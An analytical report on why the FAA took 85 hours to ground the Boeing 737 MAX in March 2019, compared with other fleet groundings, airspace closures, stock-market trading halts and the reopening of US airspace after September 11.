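On November 7, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the directive warned of a possible "impact with terrain" and referred crews to procedures they already had. If the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine other signs appeared, crews were to treat the fault as a runaway stabilizer.

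The FAA named MCAS in a draft of the directive but left it out of the final version. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's Administrator later in 2019, told the House committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that pilots needed to understand MCAS to make sense of what the aircraft was doing, and that its failure looked different from a runaway stabilizer. The second crash, four months after the directive, supports her view. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS on November 10, when Boeing described it to airlines.

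On December 3 the FAA used its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), to estimate how many more crashes the fault would cause if nobody fixed it. The analysts assumed that pilots would mishandle the fault one time in 100, that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of about 30 years, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground. They estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Under the FAA's rules, any figure above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive.

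The FAA issued its directive almost four weeks before the 15.4 estimate, although The Columbian reported that the directive was a response to it. After the estimate, the FAA kept to its existing plan of relying on pilots until Boeing changed the software.

The House committee described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That is an average over decades, for a fleet that mostly did not exist yet, so it overstates the risk in the months after the Lion Air crash. The estimate was 15.4 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, or one for every 9,350 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet grew from about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash to 387 at the time of the Ethiopian one, so between the crashes it flew for only about 113 such years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that period was about 1 in 80. Officials also expected a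 fix within months (by July 2019 in the FAA's estimate, and by April 12 under Boeing's target), so they could believe they had time to fix the aircraft without grounding it.

They should have trusted the number much less. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For a different TARAM, he had asked several FAA pilots how likely crews were to mishandle a failure, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. If the chance of a MAX crew mishandling the fault was 1 in 10, and the other inputs were right, the chance of a second crash in those 132 days would have been about 1 in 8.

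Boeing had some evidence for the more pessimistic figure. In a simulator test years earlier, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

It is still unclear which senior officials saw the estimate. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office discussed it on December 11. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with its details, and the agency refused to say who else had known. When the staff said he had decided the software changes could wait, Bahrami replied, "Yes, we did." On February 14, 2019, he and colleagues briefed the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

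Meanwhile, an FAA office drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS and found that Boeing had broken no rules. Boeing still maintained that pilots needed only reading material about the system. On March 1 the FAA agreed to test this proposal in simulators but warned Boeing that the proposal might fail. It scheduled the tests for March 13, the day it ended up grounding the aircraft.

### From March 10 to March 13

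China acted first. Its airlines had 97 MAX aircraft, a quarter of the world's fleet, but according to FlightGlobal, other countries could still attribute the Chinese ban to politics. The FAA then sent other regulators its March 11 notice, in which it acknowledged reports of similarities between the crashes but said it had no data to justify a conclusion or any action. The notice did not persuade many of them. By the end of the next day, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Oman and Mongolia had banned the aircraft, as had Britain, France, Germany and Ireland. EASA then extended the ban to the whole European Union.

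| Eastern time | Event | Hours since the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 10, 12:44 a.m. | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes | 0 |
| March 11 (Beijing time) | China grounds its 97 aircraft | About a day |
| March 11 | The FAA tells other regulators that it has no data to justify action | |
| March 12, 3:00 p.m. | EASA's suspension takes effect | 61 |
| March 12, 6:10 p.m. | The FAA's acting head finds "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" | 64 |
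| March 13 | Canada bans the MAX, hours before the United States | |
| March 13, 3:00 p.m. | The FAA grounds the MAX | 85 |

More than 40 countries, including every member of the European Union, acted before the FAA, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Accounts of the case often say 51 regulators did, but that exact figure is less certain because it depends on how one counts the EU's 28 members, some of which banned the MAX themselves before EASA's order covered them all. The size of the fleet is much more certain because the FAA's March 11 notice gave it as 387 aircraft with 59 operators, with 74 of the aircraft registered in the United States.

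The United States was not quite the last country to act, either. Japan and Taiwan grounded the MAX after it did, on March 14, although Wallace wrote in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that every other country had already done so. AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) comes closer by calling the FAA "the last major aviation regulator" to act, though that description arguably fits Japan's regulator.

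President Donald Trump announced the US grounding before the FAA had published its order, while roughly 30 MAX aircraft were over the United States. He said that any plane in the air would continue to its destination (Valley News, 2019), so compliance took a few hours and controllers had no diversions to manage. Letting the flights finish was reasonable because both crashes had happened within 13 minutes of takeoff, and a hurried landing at an unplanned airport would have had its own risks. The FAA also let airlines apply for permits to fly empty aircraft to a base for storage or repairs.

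### Why the FAA waited

The FAA said it had no data linking the crashes. On the evening of March 12, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the aircraft's performance showed no systemic problem and that no other regulator had supplied data warranting action. The inspector general later examined officials' emails, interviewed them, and largely accepted this account. According to Wallace, the inspector general found that the FAA's decision to wait for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", although he also called those processes outdated. Some early information suggested that the two crashes involved different systems.

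But the inspector general found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX while investigators worked, because the accidents looked alike (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). Managers in Seattle and Washington decided against it. On March 12 one engineer drafted a new analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted at the time that this implied a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days. Nobody finished the analysis or took it through management review, because the detailed flight data was missing.

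The December estimate, applied to 387 aircraft for 60 days, gives a chance of less than 1 percent. The second crash had raised one engineer's estimate more than thirtyfold. The draft was rough, but a large increase was right, because a second MCAS crash so soon would have been very unlikely if the December figures had been correct. An unrelated crash would also have been a remarkable coincidence. FlightGlobal considered two fatal accidents to newly delivered aircraft within five months virtually unprecedented in modern times. The crash itself was evidence of higher risk, but FAA officials gave it too little weight because it was not flight-recorder data.

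The FAA also knew more about the first crash than it at first admitted. At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson defended the decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash by saying that the FAA had not really known the root cause. In written answers afterwards, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. By November 7, 2018, it had decided that the design had to change. So in March 2019 the FAA already knew that the MAX had an uncorrected fault that could cause a crash, and it needed to find out only whether that fault had caused a second one.

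Elwell's point about the aircraft's good performance was weak for a different reason. The clean US record showed only that the fault was rare, which was already known. The pilots' unions made the same argument as Elwell. Todd Insler, who represented United's pilots, pointed out that they had flown the MAX 9 for 23,000 hours without any sign of trouble, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The Ethiopian aircraft had flown about 1,200 hours in the 115 days since its delivery. If the rest of the fleet flew at the same rate, it logged some 430,000 hours between the two crashes. A fault that destroys one aircraft in 430,000 hours has about a 95 percent chance of causing no crash in 23,000 hours.

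The United States decided to ground the plane on March 13, after evidence arrived from Ethiopia. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he joined an urgent call with Boeing that morning. The company showed the tracks of the two flights overlaid and reported that investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, the only position in which MCAS works. Bahrami then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet."

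Bahrami had an interest in this version of events, and he gave it nine months later. But the FAA's order on the day of the grounding cited the same evidence, new information from the wreckage and newly refined satellite data on the flight path. This evidence matched the pattern of the first flight and removed an obvious reason for thinking that MCAS could not have been involved, but it fell well short of proof. Investigators had recovered the flight recorders within a day of the crash, but French experts were not due to begin analyzing them until March 15. The FAA did not wait for that analysis. Like the other regulators, it acted on partial evidence, though it required a little more than they did.

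The FAA was also under pressure that morning. Canada's ban had left the United States isolated, and senators from both parties, including Mitt Romney, Ted Cruz and Elizabeth Warren, had spoken in favor of grounding. On March 13 Boeing also recommended a grounding to the FAA, though it insisted that it had full confidence in the aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler. Because the evidence and the pressure peaked within hours of each other, it is uncertain whether the FAA would have acted that afternoon on the evidence alone.

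Some critics think the FAA was reluctant to ground the MAX because doing so meant doubting its own work. The agency had certified the aircraft two years earlier, and in its May 2019 testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, it still said that it made all the key decisions in certification. The House committee argued that after the Lion Air crash, both Boeing and the FAA seemed more intent on justifying their mistakes than on confronting the problem. The deletion of MCAS from the November directive and the review that found no broken rules are both consistent with this view.

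The FAA's responsibility for certifying the MAX fails as a general explanation, however, because the agency has grounded other aircraft that it had certified. It grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires. In January 2024 it grounded 171 MAX 9s (FAA (2024)) after an incident over Portland, and its Administrator, quoted by One Mile at a Time, said it had done so "within hours". In those cases the FAA could inspect the damage. In March 2019 it had to infer the danger, and people more easily doubt an inference that reflects badly on them. So responsibility for the certification probably did some harm, by making a demanding standard of proof feel natural to FAA officials.

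In its own, broader explanation, the committee accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Bahrami had worked for McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, and between two periods at the FAA he was a vice president of the aerospace industry's trade association. He told the committee's staff that he did not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes, but the committee found emails in which he and Boeing's safety chief arranged a call about Lion Air for January 25, 2019. The committee could not establish whether the call took place.

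Most of the committee's evidence for capture concerns the years and months before the second crash. It explains well why the FAA understood MCAS so poorly and why its officials believed Boeing's assurance that pilots could cope, but it explains less about the three days in March. Bahrami's account of the call on March 13 shows how dependent the agency was on Boeing, which gathered the evidence, compared the two flights and explained the similarities before the FAA acted. Even an entirely independent official would have had to wait for Boeing or act without the comparison.

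Cost to the airlines is the easiest explanation to reject. GeekWire's *Canada grounds Boeing 737 MAX jets in wake of crash* (2019) lists 34 MAX aircraft at Southwest, 24 at American and 14 at United, together about 3 percent of the three airlines' 2,400 aircraft. Analysts at the investment bank Cowen expected the airlines to cover the gaps fairly easily. Regulators in Canada and Europe acted sooner even though the MAX made up about 10 percent of the fleet of WestJet, a Canadian airline, and 14 percent of Norwegian's single-aisle jets. China also acted sooner, and it grounded more MAX aircraft than the United States had.

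Fear of losses on the scale Boeing eventually suffered can hardly explain the US delay. The grounding lasted until November 2020 and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but nobody expected this in March 2019, when Boeing thought the new software was weeks away.

The best explanation is that FAA officials were waiting for data, as they usually did, and could keep waiting because they had spent four months treating the Lion Air crash as a pilot-training problem with a software fix on the way. They had relied on Boeing for much of that view. The FAA itself said it was waiting for data, but it would not accept the rest of this explanation.

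### Better evidence or a lower threshold?

The regulators who grounded the MAX first had a lower threshold for acting, not better evidence. Very few details of the crash had emerged by March 12, and EASA acted without knowing the cause. The FAA probably knew more than any of the early regulators, because it had studied MCAS since November and worked with Boeing on the new software. According to Shepardson, FAA officials were frustrated that other countries were grounding the MAX before they had data linking the accidents.

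Whether that threshold was better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would have done. The FAA's defenders can point to 1979, when the agency grounded the DC-10 after a crash near Chicago and investigators traced the cause to a faulty maintenance procedure. The aircraft stayed on the ground for a month although its design was not to blame. A regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion will repeatedly ground aircraft whose designs are not at fault. The regulator that certified the design has a particular reason to be careful, since others usually follow its judgment. Pilots' unions at American, Southwest and United also told the public that their members could handle the MAX.

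Critics of the delay replied that a temporary grounding, unlike a crash, is easy to reverse. Sara Nelson, who led the largest flight attendants' union, called for the aircraft to stay on the ground "out of an abundance of caution", and Romney used the same phrase. On this view, missing data is a reason to stop flying until it arrives. The FAA knew that investigators had the recorders and could expect to learn much more within days, so it could have grounded the MAX on March 11 and lifted the order within a week or two if the data had ruled out MCAS as a cause.

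The engineer's draft of March 12 estimated a 25 percent chance of an accident in 60 days, or about half a percent per day for the whole fleet. US airlines had about a fifth of the aircraft, so the chance that one of theirs would crash during the 85 hours was roughly 1 in 300. The December estimate assumed about 190 deaths per crash, which makes the expected toll of the wait a little over half a death. An earlier grounding would have left the airlines without 3 percent of their aircraft for three more days. The delay probably endangered fewer people than its reputation suggests, but it also had very little benefit.

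This calculation rests on an unfinished analysis and assumes that US crews were no better than others at handling the fault. The 132 days before the second crash were far more dangerous than the 85 hours after it. During those 132 days, the FAA knew about the fault and its estimated risk was well above the agency's own limit, while Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. Grounding the MAX in December 2018 would have prevented the second crash. No other regulator grounded it then either, which suggests that foreign regulators, despite their lower threshold, also needed two crashes to act.

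### Did each grounding make the next one easier?

FlightGlobal described the bans as a drip that became a trickle and then a torrent. One ban might have led to another through what economists call an informational cascade. A regulator who sees a colleague act may assume that the colleague knows something, and so may the next one, until many have acted on very little evidence. Officials also have their reputations to consider. A regulator that banned the MAX on March 11 was contradicting the FAA, but by the evening of March 12 most of Europe and much of Asia had banned it, and any regulator still allowing it to fly would have had no excuse if a third aircraft had crashed.

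Each ban also made later bans less disruptive, because it closed routes to other countries' airlines. Norwegian, for example, was flying the MAX across the Atlantic. Once Europe had closed its airspace to the aircraft, a US ban caused almost no further disruption on those routes.

The timing fits all of this, since the bans multiplied over two days in which little new evidence appeared. It also fits a simpler explanation, that dozens of regulators separately noticed the same alarming coincidence and took different lengths of time to meet. The order of the bans can't show which explanation is right. That would require records of what officials in each country discussed, including whether they mentioned the other bans.

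How much the FAA should have learned from the other regulators depends on whether they reached their decisions independently. If 40 regulators had each examined separate evidence and found the MAX unsafe, the FAA would have had a very strong reason to follow. But if most of them were reacting to the same two crashes and to one another, the fortieth ban added almost no evidence to the first few. Elwell could therefore reasonably discount the number of bans, but not the coincidence of two crashes that had prompted them.

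Canada's ban, issued on the morning of March 13, may have been different. The US order a few hours later used similar wording, according to the AP report in the Valley News. The two countries may have reached the same conclusion from the same satellite data, or the FAA's lawyers may have borrowed from Canada's text because they had to write an order quickly.

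## How quickly have other closures and groundings taken effect?

Authorities took from minutes to four weeks to order the other major halts, but most of the aircraft then stopped within hours. The table includes September 11 and the 2019 grounding for comparison. Each time to order is measured from the trigger listed, and a different trigger would substantially change several of the figures.

| Halt | Trigger | Time to order | Time to comply | Scale | Duration |
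| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky Shield, 1960–62 | Planned air defense exercises | Announced weeks ahead or more | None | All US civil flights | 6, 12 and 5.5 hours |
| September 11, 2001 | Second tower struck | 39 minutes to the order to land | 154 minutes | 4,546 aircraft | About two days for most airlines |
| Volcanic ash, April 2010 | Eruption in Iceland | About a day and a half in Britain | Hours | Over 100,000 flights canceled across Europe | About six days |
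| US ground stop, January 2023 | Failure of the pilots' notice system | About 11 hours | Almost none | All US domestic departures | About 90 minutes |
| El Paso closure, February 2026 | Reported use of an anti-drone laser | About a day | Short | 10 nautical miles around El Paso, below 18,000 feet | Under 8 hours |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Unstable radar and radio links | About 24 minutes | Almost none | All US departures | 4 hours 21 minutes |
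| DC-10, 1979 | Crash in Chicago | 4 days for a ban pending inspection, 12 for a full grounding | Hours | 138 US aircraft | 37 days for the full grounding |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Second battery failure | About a day (9 days from the first) | Hours | 50 aircraft, 6 of them American | Just over three months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash | 85 hours | A few hours | 387 aircraft, 74 of them American | 20 months |
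| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Panel blew out in flight | About 17 hours | Hours | 171 aircraft | 20 days |
| MD-11, 2025 | Crash in Louisville | 4 days | Almost none at UPS, which had already stopped | 167 US aircraft, including related types added later | Until each aircraft passes an approved inspection |
| Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Sudden drop in flight | 29 days | About three days | About 6,000 aircraft | A few hours for most aircraft |

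### Closures and ground stops

Only the Sky Shield exercises match September 11 in scope, but they are a poor guide to speed because they were announced in advance. The Defense Department told airlines about the first one in late July 1960, about six weeks ahead, according to *Operation Skyshield*. It began at 2 a.m. on September 10, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. The second exercise, in October 1961, grounded an estimated 1,880 airliners and 70,000 private aircraft for 12 hours. The exercises showed that the government could clear the airspace with enough notice, but did not test whether controllers could find runways for thousands of crews who had expected to land somewhere else, as they had to in 2001.

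After the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, no single authority could close Europe's airspace. Each country decided about its own, just as dozens of national regulators acted separately on the 737 MAX. But in 2010 the countries had a common rule, and they all used the British weather service's forecast of where the ash would drift. Under international guidance, pilots were to avoid any volcanic ash, however thin, so a country under the forecast cloud had little to debate. Britain stopped nearly all flights at noon on April 15, and most of northern Europe's airspace had closed by the next day. Part of that delay was the time the ash took to arrive.

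The same rule made the airspace hard to reopen. Nobody had settled how much ash a jet engine could tolerate, so regulators had no limit to compare the forecasts with. Airlines flew test aircraft through the closed areas and reported no damage. On April 20 British regulators adopted a limit, based on discussions with manufacturers, and flights resumed that night.

The FAA has ordered two nationwide ground stops since 2001, and it took far longer to order the first. On the evening of January 10, 2023, the computer system that gives pilots notices about closed runways and other hazards failed after contractors accidentally deleted files. Flights continued overnight using a telephone backup. The FAA stopped departures at about 7:20 the next morning because the backup could not handle daytime traffic. By 11 a.m. airlines had canceled more than 1,000 flights and delayed more than 6,000, according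 to contemporary reports cited by Snopes.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, controllers' radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at 3:54 and let them resume at 8:15, the longest such stop since September 11. It counted about 12,462 canceled flights but cautioned that the stop had not directly caused all of them, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026) reported that the FAA had already stopped traffic at Chicago's two main airports that afternoon because of an equipment outage. If that outage was an early symptom of the same fault, the FAA ordered the nationwide stop more than 24 minutes after the fault first appeared.

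The FAA did not know the cause when it gave the order. Investigators later traced the trouble mainly to a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's Administrator testified that a technician had failed to install the router in October and forced the installation through on November 13 despite a flaw in the fiber optic line, according to *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (Associated Press, 2026). The router then flooded the network with messages. The search for the cause determined how long the stop lasted. *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary blamed the FAA's network contractor for not isolating the router sooner.

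FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* said the agency had acted "out of an abundance of caution", the same phrase that critics had used in March 2019 to argue for grounding the MAX. In 2019 FAA officials wanted to know whether the two crashes shared a cause before they acted, but in 2026 they acted because controllers could not rely on their screens and radios. Managers order ground stops routinely and can easily reverse them, so they have little reason to wait for an explanation.

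A ground stop also still works when communications are failing, because a crew that hears nothing stays at the gate. The FAA let aircraft in the air continue. An order to land would have been much harder to give that afternoon, since controllers would have had to use the same unreliable radios. Pilots who lose contact follow their flight plans, so controllers can predict where they will go. In the Philippines on January 1, 2023, a power fault cut off radar and radio at the main control center in Manila, and traffic managers had to hold or divert nearly all flights bound for the country's major airports. The disruption lasted about six hours and affected around 300 flights.

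Airlines sometimes ask the FAA to halt their own flights. JetBlue did so on March 10, 2026, after a system outage, and the FAA canceled the stop about 90 minutes later, according to ABC News' *JetBlue flights to resume after request for ground stop, FAA says* (2026). On July 28, the FAA briefly held all American Airlines departures after a computer failure at the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA briefly grounds all American Airlines flights over IT outage* (2026). Such stops cause little dispute and give traffic managers regular practice in halting hundreds of flights.

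The FAA can also stop an activity gradually. During the government shutdown of November 2025, it phased in flight cuts at 40 airports. According to AAAE's *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025), a notice from an association of airport executives, the cuts began the day after the order and increased on November 11, 13 and 14. The airlines therefore had a week to rearrange most of their schedules.

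The closure over El Paso took effect quickly partly because the FAA skipped consultation. At 11:30 p.m. on February 10, 2026, the agency banned civil flights below 18,000 feet around the city, saying the ban would last ten days. It gave no warning and no explanation beyond "special security reasons". It lifted the ban at 7 a.m. the next morning. The Trump administration blamed drones flown by Mexican drug cartels. Unnamed officials told reporters that border officers had fired a borrowed military laser at supposed drones without coordinating with the FAA, and that one target was a party balloon. Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from New Mexico, later confirmed that the laser was the reason for the closure.

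According to that account, an FAA lawyer had spent several days warning defense and border officials that the agency would close the airspace if the tests continued. The order came about a day after the balloon incident on February 9, but several days after the first warnings. Airlines canceled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had to take other routes. The mayor complained that nobody had told the city or its hospitals. On February 26, after soldiers reportedly used a laser to shoot down a government drone, the FAA closed the airspace over a smaller community nearby but allowed rescue and medical flights with controllers' permission.

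### Fleet groundings

The DC-10 and its later version, the MD-11, are the closest thing to a repeated experiment. Each had a crash in which the left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, came off during takeoff. The first, a DC-10 crash in Chicago on May 25, 1979, killed 273 people. Four days later the FAA barred every American DC-10 from flying until mechanics had inspected its engine mountings. Many aircraft passed and flew again, but inspectors kept finding cracks, and on June 6 the agency suspended the design's certificate.

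The second crash was on November 4, 2025, when a UPS cargo aircraft lost an engine and went down in Louisville, Kentucky. The FAA again took four days to ban flights pending inspection. In its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025), the FAA acknowledged that investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off, but determined that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It had made no such finding about the MAX in 2019. Losing an engine is plainly unsafe whatever the cause, but with the MAX the FAA had to infer from flight paths that one hidden fault had caused both crashes.

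UPS had stopped flying its MD-11s before the FAA's order, according to AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11*, so the danger in the air lasted less than the full four days. On November 14 the FAA sent operators a second directive that added the DC-10 and its modernized version, the MD-10. The second directive did not bind everyone until December 1, after formal publication, but operators had already received it directly. In an April 2026 letter, Louisville's congressman asked the FAA to issue another emergency directive and ground the MD-11 permanently (Office of Rep. McGarvey, 2026).

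The FAA had acted quickly on incomplete evidence before 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 787. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. The agency announced a review of the design but let the aircraft keep flying, and the transportation secretary said he would happily board one. On January 16, another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, forcing an emergency landing in Japan. The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s, and the FAA grounded the American ones about a day after the second failure, although nobody had found the cause. As with the MAX, the agency acted only after two similar events, but in the 787 case officials had a burned battery from each aircraft to examine.

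A single event led to the grounding of the 737 MAX 9. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft over Oregon on January 5, 2024, leaving a hole in the cabin. Alaska grounded its own MAX 9s that night, and the FAA ordered a grounding the next morning. The danger was obvious, and inspectors knew exactly which part to check on the other aircraft.

For the Airbus A320 family, the order came about four weeks after the incident that prompted it, but the remedy was quick. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. It alerted airlines on November 28, and EASA, the European regulator, issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had until the end of November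 29 to replace the affected software or computers. After that, they could not carry passengers on an affected aircraft until they had made the replacement.

Airlines needed only a few hours for most aircraft, because mechanics could reload the previous software version, which engineers already trusted. By December 1, Airbus said that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed the change. The 737 MAX also had a software fault, but nobody could restore an earlier version of MCAS, because the aircraft had entered service with the flaw. The 29 days are harder to judge, because they include the time Airbus spent finding the fault and would look much worse if a second aircraft had dropped in the meantime.

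### Did the FAA become faster after 2019?

The evidence that the FAA has become faster comes mainly from the MAX 9, which it grounded in about 17 hours, compared with 85 hours for the MAX in 2019. The MD-11 grounding is evidence against this. The aircraft crashed at about 5:15 p.m. on a Tuesday and the FAA issued its order that Saturday, between 79 and 103 hours later. That is about the same as in 2019, and no faster than the four days it took in 1979 after almost the same kind of accident.

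The FAA acted after a single event in 2024 and 2025, while in 2019 it needed two crashes and still hesitated. Reform could explain the difference, but the type of evidence explains it at least as well. The FAA had also acted after a single crash in 1979, and when a part had visibly failed, it acted within four days both before and after 2019. Another case like the MAX, in which officials had to infer a hidden fault from a pattern, would better test whether the agency has changed. The A320 is the nearest candidate, but Airbus had already found that fault and had a remedy when regulators acted.

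Two FAA groundings since 2019 are too few to show a trend. The table is also biased because it lists only incidents that led to a halt, and adding more groundings would not fix this. If the FAA had never grounded the MAX, the agency's delay would not appear in the table, and its record would look better. To find out whether the FAA now acts on less evidence, a researcher would need every serious incident from both periods, including those after which the aircraft kept flying.

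### Stock exchanges stop faster

US stock trading can stop faster than aviation. Exchanges halt it automatically when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 percent each stop trading for 15 minutes, except after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

These rules stopped the market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus. The halt came at 9:34 a.m. on March 9, four minutes after the opening, and within one second on March 16. By comparison, the FAA's fastest national order in the table took 24 minutes, and the 2001 ground stop came 22 minutes after the second tower was struck.

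Exchanges can halt faster partly because their computers can stop matching buyers with sellers immediately, while planes in the air have to land. No rule could have greatly shortened the 154 minutes of landings on September 11. The time taken to order a halt is a better comparison, and it is close to zero for the exchanges because officials argued about the threshold years in advance. A preset trigger also means that officials don't have to take responsibility for a halt during a crisis, or admit that a product they approved may be dangerous.

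Suppose the FAA had been required to stop departures nationwide after a second simultaneous hijacking, and to ground any new aircraft type after two fatal crashes within six months. The first rule would have stopped departures at about 9:03 on September 11 instead of 9:25. All four hijacked aircraft had already taken off by then, so the 22 minutes would have mattered only if other hijackers were waiting to leave. The second rule would have grounded the MAX on March 10, 2019, 85 hours sooner. It would have caused very few false alarms, because such pairs of crashes are rare, but it could not have prevented the second crash. A rule that grounded every new type after one fatal crash would have prevented it, but would also have grounded many aircraft whose designs were sound.

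Stock exchanges have set their thresholds for halting trading both too low and too high. In 1988 they set the first ones at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, falls of that size became much smaller in percentage terms, and in early 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. Even so, on October 27, 1997, a fall of about 7 percent closed the market early, and many traders thought the halt unnecessary. The exchanges then switched to percentages and raised the lowest threshold to 10 percent. On May 6, 2010, the market fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, without triggering a halt. Regulators approved the present thresholds in 2012. Preset triggers therefore need regular revision, because the activity they measure changes.

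Traders can also react to the trigger itself. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. As prices approached the first threshold, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down further. On January 7 the market traded for less than half an hour before closing for the day, and the regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. An aircraft fault does not get worse because a regulator is about to act, although a hijacker who knew what triggers a closure could try to cause one.

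False alarms are more disruptive in aviation, because canceled flights leave aircraft and crews in the wrong cities long after departures resume. The European ash closures stranded millions of passengers, partly because a very strict rule treated thin ash and dense ash alike. A false alarm at NORAD on November 9, 1979, nearly led the military to ground civil aircraft. A training program had fed a simulated Soviet missile attack into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations and found within minutes that no missiles were coming. If an automatic trigger had been tied to the warning screens, it would have ordered every civil aircraft in the country to land.

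## What did the two halts cost, and how did flying resume?

Controllers emptied US airspace in about two and a half hours on September 11, 2001, and it reopened to airlines 49 hours after the order to land. The 737 MAX stopped flying within hours on March 13, 2019, but the FAA's ban lasted 20 months. In 2001 each airport could reopen once it passed a security check, while the MAX could not carry passengers again until Boeing redesigned the aircraft's software and regulators accepted the new design.

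### Reopening the airspace

On the afternoon of September 11, the FAA announced that flights would not resume before noon the next day. On September 12, Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, let diverted flights continue to their destinations, but only with their original passengers and after strict screening, according to the FAA's *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001). Airlines could also move empty aircraft, which they needed to do because their planes and crews were in the wrong cities.

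Mineta reopened the airspace to commercial flights at 11 a.m. on September 13, after meetings that ran through the previous day and night. Airlines could use only airports that had passed an 11-point security check. Staff had to empty and search the terminals, stop checking in bags at the curb, and keep people without tickets out of the boarding areas. The Command Center published a list of the airports that had complied.

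That list grew from 52 airports to at least 200 within three hours, according to AIN (2007). By 9 a.m. on September 14, the FAA had certified 421 of the 451 airports with scheduled service, according to an agency spokesman cited in the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Airport closures in the United States following the events of 11 September* (2003).

Flights returned more slowly than airports reopened. At 4:30 p.m. on September 13, AIN counted 250 airline and cargo aircraft over the United States. By the end of September 14, airlines and cargo carriers had made 9,822 flights, about an eighth of the normal total for two days, although more than 90 percent of airports were open by then. Airlines had to reassemble their schedules, and the new screening was slow. After security scares, Northwest stopped flying again on the first evening. A week after the attacks, 60 percent of commercial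 flights had returned.

| Date | What could resume |
| --- | --- |
| September 12 | Diverted flights with their original passengers, and empty aircraft |
| September 13, 11 a.m. | US airlines, at certified airports |
| September 14, 4 p.m. | Private aircraft on instrument flight plans, except near New York and Washington |
| September 15 | Foreign airlines, in stages, and Boston's Logan Airport |
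| September 19 | Most private flights by sight, away from 30 major airports |
| September 22 | Most flight training |
| October 4 | Reagan National Airport, with limited service |
| February 2002 | Three small airports in Maryland, near Washington |

Officials had much more trouble deciding about private aircraft. Mineta's first announcement on September 13 reopened the skies to "commercial and private aviation" (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Transportation Dept. Press Release on Air Travel*, 2001). At about 11 a.m., just as the order was due to take effect, he withdrew permission for private flights because the FBI and CIA were worried about them. Crop dusters could fly on September 14, but the FAA grounded them two days later over fears that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals. It let them fly again on September 18 and banned them again on September 23. The airport check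 was of little use for private flights, since a private pilot at a small field doesn't pass through a terminal.

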